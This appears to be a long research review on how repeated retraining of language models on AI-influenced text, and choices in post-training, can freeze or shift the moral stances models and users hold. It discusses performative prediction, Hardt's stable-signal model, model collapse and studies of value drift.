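Here u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, from 0 to 1, and the other letters are positive constants. People build capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Capable people produce good data, AI-generated text lowers the quality of that data, and the AI's capability rises or falls with the quality of the data it learns from.

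Wu and colleagues describe three outcomes: all three quantities grow, they settle into a fragile balance, or human capacity and data quality decline while the AI settles at a level with little diversity. They say a critical value of u separates growth from decline, but the equations don't produce a sudden change. For any fixed u above zero, the equations have exactly one resting point, which is stable and falls smoothly as u rises. If a and b are equal, for instance, H settles at 4 when u is 0.2, at 1 when u is 0.5 and at 0.25 when u is 0.8. In the simulation, the "critical" value is just where the curve for data quality bends most.

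The equations also don't complete the loop, because H doesn't depend on M. To complete it, better AI would have to make people hand over more of their thinking. That is plausible, but the equations treat u as fixed.

Retraining is continuous in this model, so the AI begins to improve or worsen as soon as the data does, and no setting controls how often retraining happens. Less frequent retraining can be roughly represented by shrinking both terms in the last equation by the same fraction, as if the AI took in good and bad data more slowly. All three quantities then settle at the same values as before, only later. If anything, this model suggests that developers should worry less about how often they retrain and more about how much people rely on AI. Wu and colleagues call the work minimal and conceptual and don't claim to have validated it. The model is also about the quality of knowledge,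 and a population's views on a moral question could drift a long way while its writing about that question remained good.

### A hundred simulated people and one authority

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents express their beliefs in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played each of 100 agents. It also played an authority whom the agents consulted. They started with opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, on four topics:

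- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for young people
- whether Citizens United, the Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, an agent asked the authority about the topic, the authority read beliefs from the group and gave a view, and the agent updated its own belief according to an assigned level of trust. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored every belief from 0 to 1. The agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, across eight runs. In the Ginsburg run, they started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

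This result differs from the mathematical model's, although it looks like strong support for it. In the equations, every belief is a weighted average of earlier ones, so agents who start out evenly divided around 0.5, and whom the AI treats alike, should end up near 0.5. Something other than this averaging moved them to 0.9.

The instructions may partly explain this result. They told agents that the authority had expertise, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and forbade agents to call the topic a complex issue. Agents also had to take an "unambiguous stance" every round, which made it hard to express a moderate view. Running the same agents with an authority that never sees the group's beliefs could help show how much the loop contributed.

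One published exchange shows double counting on a small scale. An agent thought Ginsburg's refusal to retire was selfish. The authority replied that her decision had balanced duty and resilience, but the next prompt presented the agent's own sentence as the authority's belief, apparently because of a formatting error. The agent took this as confirmation and concluded that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

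The simulation doesn't involve any retraining either. The authority's weights never change, and it gets the group's beliefs only through its prompt. The agents also get no new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues want to add in future work. The simulation can show agreement but not lock-in, because the agents have no contrary evidence to resist.

### ChatGPT users before and after version switches

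The study of real users uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They then had language models extract about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and pick out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

They arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones, such as a particular election, at the tips and broader groups further down. Their main measure of diversity compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages. Diversity is low if the two concepts in most pairs belong to the same small branch. The score runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated.

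Qiu and colleagues first hypothesized that diversity falls over time as people use the models. On value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The trends may differ because people changed how they divided tasks between the two models over the year, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden concepts.

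The second hypothesis was that diversity turns downward when a new version replaces an old one. They tested this by looking for a sudden change in the trend on the day the website switched versions, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches they could test. But at the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant fall, and one rose slightly.

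They also followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, to check that the effect didn't come from different people arriving at the site. All six estimates of the effect of version switches were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure just missed significance (p = 0.07), and one of the others was almost exactly zero (p = 0.98). Because the six measures use overlapping data, their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

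Even if the falls are real, newer training text can't explain most of them. The table uses the cutoffs and feature lists from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*.

| New version | Cutoff of the version it replaced | Its own cutoff | Improvements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | September 2021 | September 2021 | can call outside software tools |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | September 2021 | September 2021 | follows requested formats better, fixes a bug in other languages |
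| GPT-4 0125-preview | April 2023 | December 2023 | writes code better, leaves fewer tasks unfinished |

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* and OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* list the same September 2021 cutoff. So at two of the three switches, the new model's pretraining text was no more recent than the old one's and couldn't have included anything people wrote under ChatGPT's influence. Newer human ratings could still have changed the model in post-training, which the hypothesis allows for. In that case, a developer couldn't break the loop by keeping the data cutoff early.

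There are also more ordinary explanations. A model that writes better code may attract more programmers, or lead existing users to spend more time on code. Changing how the model answers also changes what people type next, because many messages are replies to what it just wrote. Qiu and colleagues point out that other companies' releases didn't coincide with the switches, which makes competition an unlikely cause. But each switch changed several things about the model at once, and their method can only detect the combined effect.

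The study also measured diversity of topics, which differs from diversity of moral opinion. Someone who argues both sides of abortion all week covers fewer concepts than someone who gives the conventional answer on abortion, taxes and immigration. Diversity of topics could therefore fall while opinions stayed as varied as before, or hold steady while everyone came to agree.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies run randomized trials with their own users, and that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test retraining itself, a company could randomly assign users to two models with the same post-training but different data cutoffs, then ask the users about their moral views some months later.

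## The case for protecting independent human text

A third view, besides retraining often and retraining cautiously, is that the make-up of the training text matters more than the timing. Each round of retraining removes some of the last model's errors if enough of the new text is independent of earlier models. When hardly any of it is, retraining monthly gives much the same result as retraining yearly.

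### Predictions that change what they predict

The theory behind this view started with simpler systems than chatbots. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and study what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that results from its use, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back.

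One of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 60% of the time if nobody made a forecast, and each forecast shifts that chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast of 60% raises the chance to 62%, a new forecast of 62% raises it to 62.4%, and with repeated retraining the forecast settles at 62.5%, where it is accurate. If the coin were public opinion, it would have drifted by 2.5 points, and checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

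(A forecaster who only cared about small errors would announce 66.7%. The coin would then land heads 63.3% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this forecast.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data and the training error rises steeply enough around its minimum. Large neural networks don't meet the second condition, so the theorem is only a rough guide to language models.

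*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) extended this theory to cover how often to deploy a model. Under *greedy* deployment, the developer releases an updated model after every new data point. Under *lazy* deployment, the developer updates the model on many data points before releasing it. In one experiment, the model estimates an average that equals 10 plus a fixed fraction of the model's own estimate. The stable estimate is 12.5 when the fraction is 0.2 and 100 when it is 0.9. Greedy deployment got close to the stable estimate sooner when the fraction was small, and lazy deployment did better when it was large. Lazy deployment also did much better in a simulation of loan applicants, where the model's influence was far too strong for the paper's proofs to apply.

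This somewhat supports cautious retraining, since waiting is better when influence is strong. But wherever the proofs apply, both schedules lead to the same stable point, and neither brings the average back to 10. Other training algorithms don't change this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a range of them also converge to a stable point.

Work on when to retrain often ignores the model's influence on new data. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of an older model's mistakes. If one retraining costs as much as a month of entirely wrong predictions, and training on data one month newer changes accuracy by at most one percentage point, their bound allows at most two retrainings in twelve months. The limit would be the same even if the previous model had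 written all the new data.

Retraining can also settle on a stable model with far more error than necessary. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that this can happen when a model affects the spread of the data as well as their average. If both effects have a strength of 0.5, the error is twice the lowest possible. Adding a suitable penalty to the training fixes this, but the developer has to know how strong the effects are to set the penalty exactly.

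### Hardt's stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence is strong. He assumes that people's responses have two parts. One is a *stable signal*, f\*, which doesn't depend on the model and has strength α. The other follows the deployed model, f(t), with strength β. Because the next model learns to match people's responses, retraining gives:

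f(t+1) = αf\* + βf(t)

If the model stops changing, f(t+1) equals f(t), and solving for it gives the fixed point αf\*/(1 − β).

For same-sex marriage, we can measure a stance as a lean, the number of percentage points above or below an even split. Suppose independent opinion is 60% in favour, so αf\* is 10. If β is 0.5, a model that starts with no lean moves to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20, which means 70% support. The model ends up ten points above independent opinion, but the drift isn't runaway, because each round adds less than the one before.

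At a β of 1 there is no fixed point, and the lean grows by ten points every round. Above 1 a fixed point exists, but retraining moves away from it. With β at 1.5 it lies at −20, or 30% support. A model that starts above that runs away towards unanimous support, and a model that starts at 25% runs away towards unanimous opposition, even though independent opinion is in favour. (The formula has no ceiling at 100%. Hardt proves a similar result for log-odds, which keeps percentages within bounds.)

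Hardt's remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty for predictions that are far from zero. With a penalty of size δ, the update becomes:

f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point is now αf\*/(1 + δ − β). For positive β, retraining converges to it whenever δ > β − 1. Hardt suggests δ = 2β as one safe choice. The table applies this choice to the marriage example, where independent opinion is 60%.

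| β | Without a penalty | With δ = 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 70% | settles at 57% |
| 0.8 | settles at 100% | settles at 56% |
| 1 | gains ten points every round | settles at 55% |
| 1.5 | runs away | settles at 54% |

The penalty prevents runaway drift in every row, but none of the results matches the majority's actual size of 60%. Hardt says that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. In his example of online video, the direction is enough because a platform only needs to rank videos by quality. A model that represents a 60% majority as 54% also gets the direction right, though it understates the majority's size.

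Even that much depends on which level of support the developer's penalty pulls towards. In the table, that level is an even split. With the same people and β at 0.5, if the penalty pulled towards 0% instead, support would settle at 23%.

Retraining can also change how questions rank by public support, if people follow the model more on some questions than on others. Suppose independent opinion leans 10 points in favour of same-sex marriage and 8 points in favour of assisted dying, and β is 0.5 for marriage and 0.75 for assisted dying. Retraining without a penalty settles at 20 points for marriage and 32 for assisted dying, which makes assisted dying look much more popular.

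Kabra and Patel also study a penalty that pulls each new model towards the previous one. In Hardt's equation, this kind of penalty doesn't move the fixed point. When β is 1.5, the stance still runs away, but more slowly. So if people's answers follow the model this strongly, gradual change isn't enough to prevent runaway drift, and something has to stay fixed from one round to the next.

Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to work out β. If their leans are 0, 10 and 15, the second step is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the independent lean is 10. A developer could use this to subtract the model's influence from public opinion. But the method only works if independent opinion stays constant. If support rises by two points every round for reasons unrelated to AI, successive steps are equal, so the method gives a β of 1 when the true value is 0.

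### How much fresh human text is enough

Hardt's results for language models are easier to relate to a training corpus. Let λ be the share of each new training set that the latest model wrote. The rest is fresh human text, which reflects current independent opinion. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would reproduce the average of the two, so its distance from independent opinion would shrink by a factor of λ each round:

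error after t rounds = λ^t × starting error

If each training set is 90% model text and 10% fresh human text, after ten rounds the error shrinks to 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its original size. In the marriage example, a model that starts at 40% when independent opinion is at 60% is 20 points off at first, 7 points off after ten rounds, and 2 points off after 22.

That is encouraging for advocates of this view, because a small supply of independent text eventually corrects the error even when models write nine times as much. The calculation assumes that the developer discards each training set after use. Developers usually keep old text and add to it, in which case the error shrinks only as t to the power of minus the fresh share. The table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

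| Fresh human share of new text | Old text discarded | All text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 10 billion |
| 25% | 8 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 100 |

At one round every four months, ten billion rounds would take more than three billion years. Progress is so slow because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing pool. If the pool starts out as large as one round's additions, 81% of the error remains after ten rounds, or 16 of the 20 points.

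When a developer keeps all text, splitting a year's additions into more retraining rounds barely helps. Starting from that same pool, a developer who retrains once a year is 19.0 points off after the first year and 16.3 after the tenth, compared with 18.7 and 15.8 for one who retrains in twelve smaller rounds a year. If the pool starts out ten times larger, the two schedules differ by less than a hundredth of a point in the first year.

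When the developer discards old text, how much the gap shrinks in a year depends mainly on the amount of fresh human text used. Dividing the same amount among more training rounds makes almost no difference. A single round at 10% fresh text reduces the gap from 20 points to 18. Twelve monthly rounds at 10% reduce it to under 6, but they use twelve times as much fresh text. If the developer instead divides the single round's supply among twelve rounds, each training set is only 0.8% fresh, and the gap at the end of the year is 18.1 points.

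The fresh share can fall over time without stopping progress, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, the shares add up to only 20%, and 81% of the starting error remains forever.

The result also applies to each question separately. A corpus that is 10% fresh overall might contain almost no fresh text on assisted dying, and then the model's stance on assisted dying would hardly move. But a developer could also commission enough new writing on a few dozen moral questions, which would be much more realistic than commissioning 10% of a whole corpus. For a corpus the size of Llama 3's, which had 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 10% would be 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly what three million people would write in a year at a thousand words a day.

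### Model collapse

Concern about recycled text was first about the quality of models, not their moral stances. *Model collapse* usually refers to models becoming useless after repeated training on earlier models' output, an idea that Shumailov and colleagues made well known in 2023. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, re-examine that work and find that its experiment with a small language model showed less damage than its reputation suggests. After several rounds of training on the model's own output, the error on real text levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level.

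The same work has a mathematical example closer to the moral problem. It fits a bell curve to some data, draws a new sample from the curve, fits another curve to that sample, and so on. The spread shrinks towards zero while the average wanders at random. If the data were opinions, minority views would disappear and the majority's stance would drift, although nothing in the procedure favours either side.

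Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, noticed that most earlier studies had deleted the old data at each round. They pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Every kind of model got worse over the rounds when the new stories replaced the previous data, but stayed as good as before or improved slightly when they were added to it.

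More data alone doesn't explain this. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used an equally large but entirely synthetic training set, the models still got worse, though more slowly. They also proved that, for simple linear models, every round adds the same amount of error if it replaces the data, so a hundred rounds add a hundred times as much as one. If the data accumulate instead, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first round.

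Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, the experiment shows the value of keeping an original dataset rather than any special property of human writing. Keeping old text also has a drawback for moral stances. Text that keeps a model close to its starting point also keeps it close to old opinions, which is why the error Hardt describes takes ten billion rounds to shrink when all text stays in the pool. Keeping everything suits someone worried about collapse, but someone worried about moral stagnation will want fresh text to outweigh the old.

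Researchers have since disputed how much accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays collapse and that fresh real data may be necessary in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and they trace much of the disagreement to these differences. For example, one image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forms of collapse mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all real data, but that losing rare kinds of text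 is a real threat.

Rare text matters for moral change because new moral views usually start with few supporters. In 2005, an essay in favour of same-sex marriage expressed a minority view, and earlier it would have been rarer still. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw rarer details disappear from their image models, which kept major features of faces, such as gender, but stopped producing glasses and accessories even when the data accumulated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that common settings for generating text make this worse. By reducing randomness, they cut unlikely continuations from a model's output, which then goes into the next training set.

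Checks on a model's general ability may not catch such changes in time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how differently models identified the occupations of men and women from short biographies. For models trained on human-written text, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 over successive rounds. For models trained on synthetic text, it reached 14 to 20, generally rising before scores on a standard knowledge test fell significantly.

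Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran an experiment closer to real retraining, adding new human text in every round. They fine-tuned small models over 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. On one set of tweets, the models lost almost no quality or diversity when one sixteenth of the training text was synthetic. The loss grew as the synthetic share rose to a half, and levelled off above that.

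Hardt's model can't produce this loss. The first language model in the experiment had trained only on human text, so its error should have started at zero and stayed there. But real language models don't reproduce their training text perfectly, and small distortions can build up. Fresh text then limits drift but no longer removes it entirely. If each round of training adds a one-point lean to a model's stance, the total lean grows to ten points when 90% of each new training set is model text, and to two points when half is.

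The kind of human text also matters. Kovač and colleagues found that retraining amplified, reduced or reversed the models' political bias, depending on the political lean of the human data. Higher-quality text and a wider range of meanings generally limited the damage from retraining, while a more varied vocabulary was associated with more damage. Text from one website had little effect on what the models generated in the style of another. Preserving Wikipedia might therefore do little to prevent drift in the stances a model picks up from Reddit arguments about abortion.

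### Whether moral opinion has a stable signal

Hardt's theory depends on something that the model doesn't influence, such as a video's quality, which is the same whether or not a platform recommends it. Moral opinion is different because people can change their minds after talking to a model.

Text from models can cause moral stagnation as well as drift, even in a model with a recent data cutoff. Hardt shows that the influence of a model's starting point still fades with repeated retraining when opinion in independent text is changing, but the model may no longer settle on a single stance. Suppose independent support for same-sex marriage rises by two points a year, and a developer retrains yearly on 10% fresh independent text and 90% model text. The model eventually trails by ten rounds of change, or 20 points, which is how far behind the frozen 2005 model was in 2015. With 50% fresh text,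 it trails by only four points.

It's a bigger problem if the model has already influenced the human authors. Suppose that half the people who write the fresh 10% repeat the latest model's stance. Only 5% of the training set is then independent, and 60% of the error remains after ten rounds instead of 35%. The result is the same if every author moves halfway towards the model's stance. In both cases the developer would correctly count 10% of the corpus as human-written, but that figure wouldn't reveal the lost independence.

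A model's influence can also last. In Hardt's equation, people who stop using a model immediately return to their independent opinion. Real people who change their minds may keep their new view for life and pass it on. Suppose the public starts at 60% support and the model at 40%. In each round, the public moves a tenth of the way towards the model, and the model retrains on a mixture that is one tenth public opinion. Both reach 50% and stay there rather than returning to 60%, because nobody holds the original opinion any more.

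This bleak result depends on people having no other source of moral views. If they also keep learning from experience, such as a colleague's wedding or a dying parent's last months, those experiences provide a stable signal, and in this example both the public and the model eventually move towards whatever the experiences support. Tomašev and colleagues include a similar pull, from social conditions, in their equations. So Hardt's theory can apply to moral opinion to the extent that people form views from things no model has shaped. People seem more likely to form views this way about marriage and end-of-life care than about digital minds, which most people may well first encounter at length in a conversation with a chatbot.

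A stable signal also isn't necessarily a good one. In 2005, preserving independent text would have preserved the majority's opposition to same-sex marriage along with the arguments that later changed people's minds. Advocates can reply that they want to protect people's ability to change their own minds, whatever they conclude, but that may not satisfy someone who cares mainly about moral progress.

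### Archives, filters and surveys

The most reliable source of independent text is a dated archive. Text that someone saved before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's influence. The copy itself has to date from then, since people can edit an old web page. But an archive falls behind public opinion, just as a frozen model does.

An archive could be more useful for comparison than as the main training text. A developer could train one small model on the archive and another on new text, then see where their stances differ. The comparison would show which questions to investigate, but not whether people or models caused a difference.

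Filters are meant to keep new human text and remove the rest. Xie and Hu describe proposals to use watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. Watermarks only help if developers add them, and nobody can make every owner of an open-weight model do so. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need their cooperation. During training, the model ignores words it already predicts with high confidence, on the theory that another model probably wrote them. In the experiments, models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.

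This method may work less well for moral stances. People also write predictable sentences, especially about things they agree on, so the method could remove common moral views along with machine text. It could also miss an unusual argument written by a model.

Even so, an imperfect filter can help a lot. Suppose a corpus has 90 parts model text and 10 parts human text, and half the human authors repeat the model's stance. Without a filter, the independent share is 5%, and in Hardt's model, with old text discarded, it takes 45 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its starting value. A filter that removes nine tenths of the model text and no human text leaves 9 parts model text, 5 parts influenced human text and 5 parts independent text. The same reduction then takes eight rounds. But filters can also remove human writing that should be kept, as the list of banned words did with pages by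 and for LGBTQ people.

A developer could instead try to measure independent opinion by surveying people who rarely use AI. A random sample of 1,000 is accurate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drift. But the results would be hard to interpret, because these people may differ from AI users in other ways. If older people use AI less and are also less supportive of same-sex marriage, the survey would show a gap between users and non-users that models didn't cause. Weighting the sample by age would help, but it wouldn't correct for people who avoid AI because of their moral or religious views. As AI use spreads, the remaining non-users are also likely to become less typical of the population. And models can still influence them indirectly, through the news they read and the friends they talk to.

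A better design would follow the same people over several years, starting before they use chatbots much, or pay a randomly chosen group to stop using them for some months. Neither design removes second-hand influence, but the random one removes the differences between people who choose AI and people who avoid it. A survey also produces far too little text to affect pretraining. A developer who wanted a model's stances to match the survey would have to compare the model's answers with people's and correct the model in post-training.

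## The case that developers' later training decides

If a developer can correct a model's stances in post-training, the age of the pretraining text may hardly matter. Suppose a model is pretrained on text up to 2005, so 40% of its answers favour same-sex marriage. A developer in 2015 could write example answers that reflect current opinion and train the model on them, so that the released version answers like the public of 2015. Another developer could make a model with a 2015 cutoff ten years out of date by training it on answers from 2005. Anyone who thinks released models work roughly like this will pay more attention to the example answers, ratings and written rules than to data cutoffs.

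There is strong evidence that post-training can override what a model learned in pretraining. It is less clear whether post-training determines most of the stances users see, because almost nobody has varied the date of the pretraining text while keeping the post-training the same.

### Eighty questions and answers

In an early demonstration from OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). On human characteristics, for instance, they wanted the model to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

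They then prepared 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The answers can't have totaled more than about 27,000 words, the length of a very short book.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on this set. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, read answers to new questions and scored how well they matched the chosen positions on a scale of 1 to 5. The 80 examples raised the scores in every category, and the effect was greatest in the largest models. On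 most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its earlier accuracy. Both the examples and the control passages made the models less toxic, but the examples had a larger effect.

So few examples were probably enough because GPT-3 had already learned from its corpus how people with many different views write, and the examples only had to select among those views. A 2005 corpus would have contained essays by supporters of same-sex marriage, so a small set of examples could make a model trained on it answer more like them. The method would probably work less well for a moral idea that nobody had yet written about.

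The test questions all came from the same eight categories, so the experiment is weak evidence about other moral questions. Fine-tuning also had effects that presumably nobody chose. When Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases about Jewish people, the largest model produced mainly insults and references to genocide before fine-tuning, and a stereotype about intelligence afterward.

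### Which part of post-training matters

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances throughout post-training. The study started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen 3 family. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then goes through *preference optimisation*, where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

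Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, and gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Each copy answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. The team could then see how far and how early the average for each stance moved during a stage of training.

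For supervised fine-tuning, they compared two popular datasets: WildChat, the ChatGPT conversations in which Qiu and colleagues had looked for signs of lock-in, and Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model also became mostly neutral after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca, although a different company had assembled its pretraining text.

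These results match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on the 11 topics were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The datasets' makers mainly wanted to record real conversations or teach models to follow instructions, and the moral stances were incidental.

This supports looking at post-training, but it also shows another way a new model can acquire old stances. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a position rather than balanced discussions. Bhatia and colleagues trace these refusals to GPT-3.5. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on such answers teaches it the habits of a model with a data cutoff of September 2021. Even if the new model's cutoff were June 2026, its answers on immigration could reflect choices made for a model whose data ended almost five years earlier.

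Preference optimisation had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two widely used datasets: PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback; DPO, which ProgressGym also used; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which seems fair for abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points in one set of runs. But support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

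They suspected the effect was usually small because of the data. In both datasets, the better and worse answers tended to differ in style or length but take much the same stance. So they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained the models once with the supporting answers marked as better and once with the opposing ones. The table shows how much the share of answers taking the preferred stance changed, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

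| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | support | +4 | +42 | +33 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | oppose | 0 | +61 | −1 |

With DPO, the same model supported or opposed abortion in more than 80% of its answers, depending only on which answers the researchers had marked as better. With PPO, its stance hardly changed, because the algorithm penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point. Bhatia and colleagues found that weakening this penalty let stances shift further. But even with the penalty, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points for another combination of model and dataset in their appendix.

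So a developer can change a model's stance in post-training, and may do so by accident. But every comparison here changes the post-training and keeps the pretraining text the same, and Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two to future work.

### Stances that change without newer text

Released models provide indirect evidence. If post-training determines a model's stances, those stances should differ between companies even where the pretraining text overlaps, and between versions pretrained on the same corpus.

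Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 short scenes to 21 models from six companies. In one scene, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those a representative sample of Americans had given.

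On average, the models judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience more leniently. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

Models from the same company give similar ratings, as we would expect if post-training decides those ratings. But companies also filter and mix their pretraining text differently, and Kirgis says he can't tell which stage is responsible. The finding about capable models also calls for caution, because the American ratings come from a study published in 2015. If Americans have changed their minds since then, a model that matched today's public would still differ from the study's average. Kirgis calls his results preliminary and suggests using several human samples. A new survey with the same scenes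 would also show how much of the difference is due to the age of the American ratings.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarises several comparisons between versions of the same product. One found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two GPT-3.5 versions had the same training-data cutoff, so newer text can't explain the changes in that model. However, the tasks weren't mainly about moral views.

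Two of the studies Kaplan describes are more directly relevant. Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a name can later point to an updated version, as "chat-latest" can. According to Kaplan, neither study reports how small a change it could have detected. Neither result isolates the effect of post-training, since a new version may also have a newer pretraining corpus.

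In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put matched questions about moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. Even the weights should have been the same both times, because Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, though the software that serves the model can change. With reasoning off, the effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about vets. However, the difference between its answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" stayed at −0.273.

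A user could therefore get an opinion on a question in June and a refusal in August from what the developer calls the same model. Huang couldn't identify the cause, and none of this shows that the model's moral stance changed.

Huang's main experiment also shows how easily researchers could mistake a model's answering habit for a stance. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly said "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action. If it answered questions about same-sex marriage this way, it would look strongly conservative in a survey that asked only about approval and strongly liberal in one that asked only about opposition. If a later version lost this habit, its moral views would appear to have shifted greatly in the approval survey, even though only its tendency to say "no" had changed.

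Reasoning settings can also affect a model's moral stance. Huang had models rate the options in each dilemma on a scale from −1, fully favouring the course that follows a moral rule, to +1, fully favouring the one with greater overall benefit. On one medical dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini moved from −0.28 with no reasoning to +0.66 at a high setting, but Claude Opus 5's ratings barely changed at the maximum setting. So for some models, a setting the customer chooses can affect the stance users see as much as years of change in public opinion might.

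### A second cadence

Companies increasingly write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A developer can revise such a document and repeat the post-training without collecting a new corpus, so the document can change on its own schedule. For example, Anthropic could train Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 towards different rules even though they share a cutoff. A developer could also train a model with new pretraining text to follow an old document.

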